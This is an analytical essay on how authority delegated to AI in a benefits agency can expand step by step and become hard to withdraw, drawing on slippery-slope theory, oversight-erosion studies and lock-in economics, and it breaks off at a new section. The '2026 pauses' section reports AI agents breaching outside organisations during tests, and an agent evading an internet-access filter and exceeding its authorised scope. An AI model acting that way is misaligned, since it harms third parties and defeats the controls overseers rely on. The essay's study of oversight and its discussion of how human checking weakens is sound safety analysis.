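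Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, often ask permission before they act. Frequent requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that Anthropic added an "Auto Mode" to Claude Code partly to reduce this fatigue. The burden of checking each action became a reason to let the agent do more without being checked.

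### Changed attitudes

A grant can also persuade people that further grants are right. If Congress has banned peyote, presumably after consulting experts, someone who knows little about drugs may reasonably conclude that peyote is dangerous. Volokh expects this inference to be more common when people have no strong views, trust the institution and find the subject complicated. New caseworkers who find an AI already recommending decisions may well fit that description.

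What people infer from an earlier decision depends on which of the reasons for it they remember. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to obtain the numbers a person had dialled. One reason was that callers knew the telephone company recorded those numbers, because some of them appeared on their bills. More than twenty years later, when a similar question arose about internet tracking, people cited the case but had largely forgotten that reason, which didn't apply to the internet.

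The agency allowed AI recommendations because they were accurate and because a caseworker still made the decision. Years later, people may remember only the first reason. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes in law and policy, stresses that policy decisions usually need a justification, so one decision can lead to the next through the reasons given for it as well as through the action itself. The agency abolished signatures because reviewers reversed almost nothing, and that reason would equally justify abolishing the samples.

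*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments on why people find some of these arguments convincing. The more similar the start and end of a slope were, the more likely people were to see them as belonging to the same category. The explanation is that adding something new to a category makes people reconsider where its boundary lies. If a country legalises cannabis, for instance, it becomes easier to imagine another drug in the legal category. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) summarises the research as showing that people also respond to how probable the steps seem and to who is making the argument.

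These experiments are about persuasion, so they can't establish that one grant of authority leads agencies to make the next. They do suggest that people might misjudge where the agency's steps could lead. Drafting a letter looks very different from writing the rules on disability, so an argument that one leads to the other will tend to sound weak. But each step closely resembles the next, and each could slightly shift the boundary of "things we let the AI do".

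People's attitudes to an option can also depend on the alternatives. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants preferred a mid-range camera to a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, the mid-range model beat the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. At the agency, checking only a sample of the AI's decisions may look radical when the alternative is having a caseworker decide every claim, but moderate once somebody has proposed no checks at all.

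The agency could test whether using AI recommendations changes attitudes by asking staff whether an AI should ever write the rules, before and after it introduces the recommendations. It could ask the same question at a similar office that hasn't introduced them. If support rises only at the agency, and rises even among staff who never saw the error figures, using the recommendations is probably changing minds. If support rises only among staff who saw good figures, they may be learning from evidence.

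### Small changes

People have little time for small decisions and often leave them to whoever seems to know best. Volokh gives the example of a ban on a type of rifle that hardly anyone owns. Most voters wouldn't bother to form a view, and those who objected strongly would look like extremists. Reporters also lose interest in a long series of changes, so the sixth or seventh gets less coverage than the first.

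If the agency's managers cut the samples from one decision in fifty to one in sixty, they probably wouldn't take the change to the board. After seven cuts of the same proportion, officials would be checking about one in 180. This can happen just because each cut is too small to be worth an argument, even if nobody has become more favourable to AI and no cut makes the next one easier.

A ministry with many local offices could test this by presenting the cuts one at a time to half the offices' boards and the whole reduction at once to the other half. If the first group accepts the cuts and the second rejects them, boards are tolerating small changes. If both groups decide alike, some other mechanism must explain the step-by-step reduction. Volokh accepts that a series of small changes can sometimes provoke more opposition than one large change.

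### Power and momentum

A decision can change who has influence over the next one. Suppose half of a population owns guns and opposes a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half supports it by 75% to 25%. Overall, 47.5% support the ban. If a law requiring expensive safety classes gradually reduces gun owners to 40% of the population, overall support rises to 53%, even though the level of support within each group hasn't changed.

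Automation could do the same to the agency's workforce. Caseworkers leave as the AI takes over their tasks, and the technical staff who replace them on committees are more likely to favour the next grant. The vendor may also earn more with each grant and spend some of the money on lobbying. Volokh expects something like this if a state legalises marijuana but bans advertisements for it, because the ban would have to survive opposition from a new industry that wants to advertise.

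Anyone with the committee's records could check whether new votes for delegation came from new members or from old members who changed their minds. A vendor on a flat fee would have less reason to push for further delegation, and caseworkers with guaranteed seats would keep some of their influence as their numbers fell. If support rose just as fast with both the flat fee and the guaranteed seats in place, political power wouldn't be the explanation.

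Momentum works by changing how powerful each side seems. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, its supporters expected more victories. Volokh's explanation is that legislators didn't know exactly how much damage the gun lobby could do them, and its defeat suggested they had overestimated it. At the agency, a union that lost the fight over AI recommendations might look too weak to be worth consulting about signatures. If formal objections stopped but an anonymous poll found as much opposition as before, that would suggest momentum.

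Volokh doesn't think every mechanism operates in every case. When he considers whether gun registration would lead to confiscation, he finds it fairly plausible only that registration would do so by making confiscation cheaper and legally easier. He also says his analysis badly needs empirical research. At the benefits agency, lower costs and the unpopular middle position seem the most likely to matter, because they work even if everyone is well informed and nobody's opinion changes. Momentum seems the least likely, since a director and a union that negotiate every year should already know each other's strength. It could matter more between agencies, if ministers watch the first one to see how much automation will hurt them politically.

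### When success justifies the next step

Volokh also describes slippery slopes that begin with a mistaken evaluation. A government introduces a policy, things improve for some other reason, and people credit the policy and ask for more of it. He thinks the risk is greater when benefits are easier to measure than harms and when the policy's backers run the evaluation. Both could easily be true at the agency. Waiting times are easy to measure, but a claimant who is wrongly refused and gives up may never appear in the figures. The managers who bought the AI may also be the ones who evaluate it.

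Under graduated delegation, success at one step is the official reason for moving to the next. This is often reasonable, since an AI that has made a hundred thousand good recommendations will probably make good ones on similar claims tomorrow. But the record is weaker evidence of what would happen without caseworkers, because some of the success was due to them. Caseworkers also find the errors, so the record depends on how carefully they check.

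Suppose the AI gets 40 recommendations wrong in every 1,000. At first the caseworkers catch 32 of them, and eight reach claimants. After a year of mostly good recommendations, the caseworkers read less carefully and catch only eight, so 32 reach claimants, four times as many as before. The correction rate has fallen from 3.2% to 0.8%, which makes the AI look four times as good even though it makes just as many errors. The agency then uses the lower correction rate to justify no longer checking every claim.

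This mechanism is specific to earned trust. It works only if people check the AI's work less carefully as its successes repeat, and it doesn't require lobbying or confusion about principles.

### Whether human checking weakens

Experiments leave little doubt that people will accept wrong answers from an AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short reasoning problems designed to have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult a ChatGPT assistant built into the survey. Without telling the participants, Shaw and Nave made the assistant give correct answers to some problems and confident wrong answers to others.

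People with the assistant used it on slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was programmed to be right and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half the assistant's answers were wrong.

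Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. It goes further than automation bias because the person stops reasoning about the problem altogether. In a second experiment, with 485 people, participants followed wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). In a third, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right, but the assistant's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

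That matters for caseworkers, who get much worse feedback than the participants did. A caseworker who approves a wrong refusal may not hear about it until the claimant appeals months later, if the claimant appeals at all. But caseworkers are trained for the job and responsible for the result, while the participants were solving puzzles.

AI advice may also discourage people from admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to give that answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. At the agency, a caseworker who admits to not knowing will often ask for another medical report. The experiment used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so it doesn't show how people respond to an AI with a good record.

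None of these experiments follows people through a long run of successes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer by examining how people review code written by AI agents. It divided reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience. From the least to the most experienced group, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

Declining scrutiny would produce this pattern, but so would better code. The paper compares how the same 108 reviewers treated different agents, which can help show whether one agent improved but can't rule out that they all did. Experienced reviewers also took longer over their reviews, which seems to count against carelessness, but the paper suggests that they may have had larger backlogs or left routine AI code until last. If the elapsed time includes time a review spent waiting, it can't show how carefully they reviewed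 the code.

In interviews and a survey, practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which reports these accounts, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Organisations that treat a high approval rate as evidence that their staff trust the AI may therefore be seriously misled.

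*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble, but they do show that people can choose it without being persuaded that the agent is safe.

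In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the observation that operators of a more capable automatic system get less practice and are less prepared to step in when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which lead users to check even less.

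Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and report no experiment of their own. They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, and respond that search engine users judge a document, whereas agent users are asked to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt, especially in an organisation that tells them promptly when they have approved a mistake.

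They also propose ways to measure whether oversight is working. One would help show whether caseworkers are correcting the AI less often because it has improved or because they are checking less carefully. The agency could plant known errors among the AI's recommendations. If caseworkers catch 80 out of 100 in the first month and 78 a year later, their checking has held up, and a falling correction rate is evidence that the AI has improved. If they catch only 20 a year later, the agency shouldn't use the falling rate to justify another grant of authority. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measuring people's performance can distort it. Caseworkers might learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

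### When the objections hold

Opponents can use a slippery slope argument against almost any reform. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote in 1985 that people exaggerate so many of these claims that experts can sneer at all of them. Sneering is fair when a critic only lists worse and worse outcomes, but much less so when she identifies which cost will fall or which managers will switch sides, because the agency can then check her prediction.

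She also has to weigh the risks of refusing. If the agency rejects AI recommendations and its backlog doubles, an angry minister might impose full automation. Volokh accepts that blocking a modest measure can sometimes make a drastic one more likely. He also worries that good first steps will fail only because people fear the later ones, a problem he calls the "slippery slope inefficiency".

David Enoch (2001) made a slippery slope argument against using slippery slope arguments. He argued that people who accept good ones will probably slide into accepting bad ones, because the weaknesses that make slopes slippery also make people poor at telling the two apart. Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, reply that this argument fails on conceptual and empirical grounds. The later experiments by Corner and colleagues also give some reason to think that people discriminate between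 slope arguments, although they can do so and still be wrong. Enoch's warning is most persuasive where nobody will check the prediction, as in a newspaper column. An agency that asks for a mechanism and a test before it accepts a slope argument has some protection against bad ones.

The people who decide later whether to stop may not be the people deciding now. Volokh makes this point against the argument that an agency which can stop now can also stop later, and so need not stop yet. The director who approves AI drafting may be sure she would never let an AI write the rules, but her successor will face lower costs, a different staff and a longer record of apparent success.

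A clear rule can bind that successor. Volokh argues that constitutional rights can make modest laws easier to pass, because voters who trust the courts to block a total gun ban have less reason to fear gun registration. In the same way, a union might accept AI recommendations if a statute allowed only human officials to refuse benefits. This works if the statute is clear enough to enforce and the people who want the next grant of authority can't easily repeal it.

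But such a statute controls only formal authority. An official who signs every refusal without reading the file complies with it, even though real authority has passed to the AI. To slow that shift too, the statute would have to set a standard for the checking, such as a minimum share of planted errors that officials must catch.

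## Why authority given to AI is hard to take back

If an agency mistakenly lets AI decide claims, the harm is limited as long as the agency can withdraw that authority once it discovers the mistake. The director signs an order, caseworkers start deciding claims again, and the agency has lost some money but learned from the mistake. Graduated delegation is appealing largely because mistakes could be corrected this way. Critics reply that delegation works as a ratchet, meaning that authority is easier to give than to take back. The director may keep the right to withdraw the AI's authority for decades, but doing so could become so expensive that no director would.

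### How the way back closes

The agency loses its staff first. Suppose it had 200 caseworkers when it moved to sampled checks, and it doesn't replace people who leave. If 15% leave every year, 89 remain after five years and about 54 after eight. Rebuilding also gets slower as the numbers fall, because experienced caseworkers train the new ones. If each can train one recruit a year, an agency with 100 caseworkers can get back to 200 in a year, but an agency with 12 needs more than four years.

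Meanwhile, other organisations come to depend on the AI's decisions. Suppose the AI gives every claimant a disability score. The housing department starts using the score to allocate adapted flats, the transport office uses it to issue parking permits, and the appeals tribunal redesigns its forms around it. Caseworkers decide claims by reading the files and don't produce a score, so returning the decisions to them would disrupt three other services, whose managers had no part in giving the AI its authority.

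Work also speeds up. Suppose an agency had 200 caseworkers who each decided five claims a day, or 1,000 in total, before an AI replaced them. Once answers arrive in minutes, more people apply, and officials start reassessing existing claimants every few months instead of every few years. If the AI now makes 4,000 decisions a day, the agency would need 800 caseworkers to replace it, four times as many as it had before. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares advanced automation to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. It forecasts that people will also lose the skills they would need to take over, so shutting the AI off would threaten their own livelihoods.

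The agency could cut its workload by going back to slower reassessments, but many people would object. The treasury has already spent the savings, and the vendor has a contract to protect. Claimants who get an answer in minutes don't want to wait weeks for one. The people the AI wrongly refused would gain most from a return to caseworkers, but many are unlikely to campaign for it because they don't know a caseworker would have decided differently.

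### Weizenbaum's warning

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in it that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Carr, 2008, *Eliza's World*). Weizenbaum had written Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and became a critic of computing after seeing how readily people credited the program with empathy.

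Weizenbaum admitted that this is virtually a tautology. He thought it useful because it reminds people that introducing a computer into some activity may be an irreversible commitment, even if nobody meant it as one. He also argued that post-war society could have survived without computers, but American government and business adopted them so enthusiastically that society soon took a form that couldn't survive without them. On this view, an institution's need for its computers today is no evidence that it needed them when it bought them.

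Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, answered by copying Weizenbaum's passage and replacing "computer" with "printing". The passage was just as true of printing, which also reshaped society and became indispensable. Kelly thinks people are better off for it, and he concludes that being pervasive and irreversible isn't in itself a reason to worry about a technology.

Kelly is right that a ratchet can hold a good arrangement in place as firmly as a bad one. If the agency's AI decides claims better than the caseworkers did, losing them may not matter much. But a ratchet makes it more important to be right the first time, and graduated delegation is supposed to make that unnecessary. Printing is also an easier case because people can correct a bad book by printing a better one. The agency can correct its AI only if somebody can still recognise a wrong decision.

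### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a market can become stuck with one technology even if everyone chooses sensibly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference between driving on the left and the right. At first they use both sides of the road. Once one side, not necessarily the better one, gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else has a strong reason to join it, and a small payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch.

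His better-known paper, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analyses a model of the same kind. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

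*a* + *r·n*<sub>A</sub> from choosing A, and *b* + *r·n*<sub>B</sub> from choosing B,

where *a* is larger than *b*, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> count the earlier adopters, and *r* is the value that each of them adds. This person gives up A and chooses B once B's lead, *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>, exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. From then on, everybody chooses B.

Suppose benefits agencies choose in turn between AI and caseworkers, and each is equally likely to prefer either. An agency values the method it naturally prefers at 4.5 units more than the other, but each adoption adds 1 unit to a method's value, because suppliers improve it and colleges teach it. Agencies follow their natural preferences until one method is five adoptions ahead, and then every later agency chooses that method. Reaching that lead takes 25 agencies on average, and either method is equally likely to win. If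 AI wins and another 100 agencies adopt it, its lead is 105. Even an agency that naturally prefers caseworkers would then be 100.5 units better off with AI, so a subsidy of 50 units for employing caseworkers would not change its choice.

The result depends on *r* being positive. If each adoption made AI less attractive, perhaps because qualified auditors became scarce, the two methods would share the market. Adopters in Arthur's model also choose only once, so the model doesn't directly describe an agency that wants to reverse its decision. But it does explain why the alternative might be worse by the time the agency looks for it. An agency that wants caseworkers back after 20 years may find that no college trains them and no software firm supports their work.

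Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in is common. They point out that keeping an inferior technology is a mistake only if people know of a better one and could switch to it for less than the improvement is worth.

### When revoking a grant stops paying

That objection is correct, and it explains how a fault can go uncorrected at an agency whose managers all behave sensibly. Suppose the agency discovers that its AI is faulty. Revoking the AI's authority would bring a benefit of 10 units, counting all the future harm this would prevent. The drawbacks of revoking it amount to 2 units at first, but they grow by 25% a year as caseworkers leave and other services come to rely on the AI.

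| Years since the grant | Gain from revoking | Cost of revoking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 11.9 | −1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.6 | −8.6 |

If the agency finds the fault before year 8, it should revoke the grant. From year 8, revoking is no longer worthwhile and the agency should tolerate the fault, even though the director still has the same legal power to revoke. If the fault has a one-in-ten chance of being found each year, the agency will find it too late almost half the time.

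A more serious fault extends the deadline only a little. If revoking the AI's authority would gain 20 units instead of 10, it stops being worthwhile in year 11. Slowing the rise in costs helps much more. If the agency keeps enough caseworkers' skills current to hold the increase to 10% a year, revoking authority over a 10-unit fault remains worthwhile until year 17. An expiry clause, which makes a grant of authority lapse unless someone renews it, would force the agency to reconsider but wouldn't lower the cost of going back.

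The deadline also depends on who benefits from removing a fault. Much of the benefit goes to claimants, while the agency pays for the change. If the agency counts only half the benefit, it will no longer revoke the AI's authority from year 5 on, even though the total benefit of revoking it would still exceed the cost.

The example leaves out two things that favour the defenders of delegation. First, the harm from a fault may grow as the AI handles more claims. If the harm also grows by 25% a year, the benefit of revoking the AI's authority stays at five times the cost. Second, the agency may be able to repair the AI without withdrawing its authority, for instance by correcting how it reads psychiatric reports. The ratchet therefore matters most for faults whose harm grows slowly and which the agency can't repair or can't recognise.

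To avoid this trap, an agency has to consider, when it grants authority, that it may lose the ability to take that authority back. If it waits until it finds a fault, then by year 8 doing nothing will be the correct choice, however carefully it calculates. A local justification that compares error rates before and after the grant leaves out this loss.

### Evidence that people lose skills

How quickly authority becomes harder to take back from AI depends partly on whether people get worse at the work AI helps them with. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how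 well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

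Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

When the doctors in the study used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about three points higher than the rate without AI in the same months, but about three points lower than the rate before AI arrived. The second difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because their doctors had already become worse at working without it. If so, people could mistake a loss of human skill for proof that AI deserves more authority.

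There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. The study was observational, and Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which would also happen if those earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

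Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the results surprised him and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

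A Norwegian trial from June 2026 found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies, done before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

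| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it.

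The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial ran from 2021 to 2025, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall of about five percentage points. The trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found them.

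Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would make sense if the Polish doctors were paying less attention rather than losing ability. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and a habit of looking less carefully could carry over to days without AI.

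The Norwegian trial is the closer match for an agency that wants to take authority back, and its result is encouraging. But every doctor in both studies still held the instrument, examined the bowel and decided what to remove, much like caseworkers who get recommendations but still decide claims. At the sampled-checks rung, most caseworkers stop deciding claims, and after several years many of them have left. The colonoscopy studies can't show how well people would resume work they had given up altogether. The agency could find out by having a few caseworkers decide claims without AI every year and comparing their error rates.

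### Governments that withdrew algorithms

Governments have withdrawn automated systems several times, so a strong version of the ratchet claim, that delegated authority is never taken back, is false. None of the three systems below was an advanced AI, but each determined or influenced decisions that mattered a great deal to people. They are also a biased sample, because people study the systems that governments withdrew after a scandal and hear much less about faulty ones still in use.

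From 2015 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used annual tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The system averaged a year's income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. The system then raised a debt unless the person could prove otherwise. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand.

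From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. Their rulings applied only to individual cases, and the government didn't appeal them but kept using averaging this way. It backed down in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, backed by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It refunded A$751 million, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

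While Robodebt ran, officials could still check incomes by asking for payslips and bank statements, and the government has not gone back to raising debts from income averages alone. A lack of staff or skill therefore does not explain why the scheme took so long to end. In this case, the people who benefited from the scheme kept it going. The government had counted the expected savings in its budget, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had received legal advice against the method before it began.

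The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because people couldn't find out how the system worked. The government didn't appeal.

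SyRI was easy to withdraw because the government had used it in only a few places, and the human investigators who had always followed up its reports could carry on without it. It is less clear that the authority stayed withdrawn. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, reported in *The Algorithm Addiction* (2022) that officials had gone on using a slightly adapted version in poor neighbourhoods. The Dutch parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". The court had objected to inadequate safeguards, so its ruling left the government free to try again with better ones.

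**England's exam grades.** When the pandemic led the government to cancel exams in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The model adjusted the grades, largely to fit each school's past results. When A-level results came out on 13 August, almost 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a university place.

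Pupils protested, lawyers prepared challenges and members of the governing party complained. Scotland had already abandoned a similar method. On 17 August the government let pupils keep whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the model's. As a result, top grades rose sharply and universities rushed to find room for more students. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned that month. The model was never used again. Teachers decided the grades in 2021, and exams resumed in 2022.

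The government could reverse itself in four days because schools had already submitted a complete set of human judgements. The model was also new, so only that summer's university admissions had come to depend on it. The harm was easy to see, since hundreds of thousands of pupils learned their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, received their letters separately over several years, and many assumed the debt was their own fault.

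In all three cases, the government revoked the system while going back was still fairly easy. Little else depended yet on SyRI or the exam model, and Robodebt had run for about four years in an agency that still knew how to check incomes properly. Even so, outsiders had to force the change. The cases therefore give some reassurance about young systems that visibly harm people in countries with independent courts and a free press. They are little help in judging whether a government could withdraw a system that had run for 15 years and whose human predecessors had retired.

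### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their AI agents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

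Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training had evaded a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October,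 because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

The companies imposed these pauses themselves, without an order from any court or regulator, although OpenAI acted in July only after its agents' victim had raised the alarm. The known effects were weeks of delay and a shelved product, and neither company has published a financial estimate of them. OpenAI restarted the large training run within weeks, once it was satisfied with its controls, and so chose to restore the authority it had withdrawn.

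The pauses show that a developer can stop its agents at some commercial cost, even in a competitive market. But they mostly affected training and testing, which no hospital or benefits office relies on day to day, so the companies didn't need people ready to take over a service. Companies would find it harder to withdraw AI from work they depend on themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. If a fault forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude from that work, its engineers would have to write several times as much code themselves or accept much slower progress.

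## Why the process has no natural stopping point

An agency that will struggle to take authority back should stop delegating before it has given away too much. It therefore has to recognise the step that goes too far, but a long series of small, attractive steps may not contain one that looks like a mistake. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who ruins his life through choices that each seem sensible, and philosophers have argued about this problem since.

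### The self-torturer

The man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may try out any settings he likes, and then the dial goes back to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he may never turn the dial down.

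At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in serious pain. He would give back all the money to switch the device off. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that this makes sense even if the pain is not very intense at any one moment, because it will last the rest of his life.

At setting 0, the man prefers to move to setting 1 because the two feel the same and setting 1 pays $10,000. A week later he prefers setting 2 to setting 1 for the same reason, and so on up to the last step. If his preferences were transitive, preferring 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 would mean preferring 2 to 0. Repeating that step would mean preferring 1,000 to 0, which he doesn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, his preferences form a loop in which he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last.

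The self-torturer knows from the beginning how the series ends, and that knowledge seems to be what makes him irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare him with a man who forgets the earlier steps each week, thinks his pain comes from an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. The forgetful man ends up in the same agony, but he acts reasonably given what he knows.

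An agency can easily lose track of the steps it has already taken. A director who takes over when staff already check only a sample of the AI's work sees a single proposal, to let the AI write the guidance. If the files don't show how the agency reached that point, she has little reason to see the proposal as one of a series.

### When the chooser is a society

The twenty firms described earlier harmed themselves because each bore only a twentieth of the loss it caused, but the self-torturer ends up in agony even though he bears all of his own losses. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied this puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). She argued that even a completely united group can follow well-informed and understandable preferences to disaster if each step has a negligible effect. Merging the twenty firms would solve the problem of shared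 losses, but the merged firm might still reach disaster through a series of negligible steps.

The reasoning is familiar from climate change. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) cites the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines taking a gas-guzzling car out for fun. The drive gives him some pleasure and its emissions do no meaningful harm, and the same would be true of the next drive.

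A society faces some difficulties that the self-torturer doesn't. He receives both the money and the pain, so he can weigh one against the other. At the benefits agency, the treasury gets the savings and wrongly refused claimants suffer the harm, so there may be no single set of preferences to consult. The self-torturer can also try setting 900 for an afternoon before he commits to anything, but a country can't briefly try out a future where AI makes most of its decisions. The people who choose at the later steps may also have grown up with the earlier ones, and so may want different things from the people who began.

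A society has the advantage that it can sometimes take back authority it has delegated, as the British government did with exam grades. The puzzle therefore applies most closely to grants of authority that would be very hard to withdraw.

### Denying that every step is harmless

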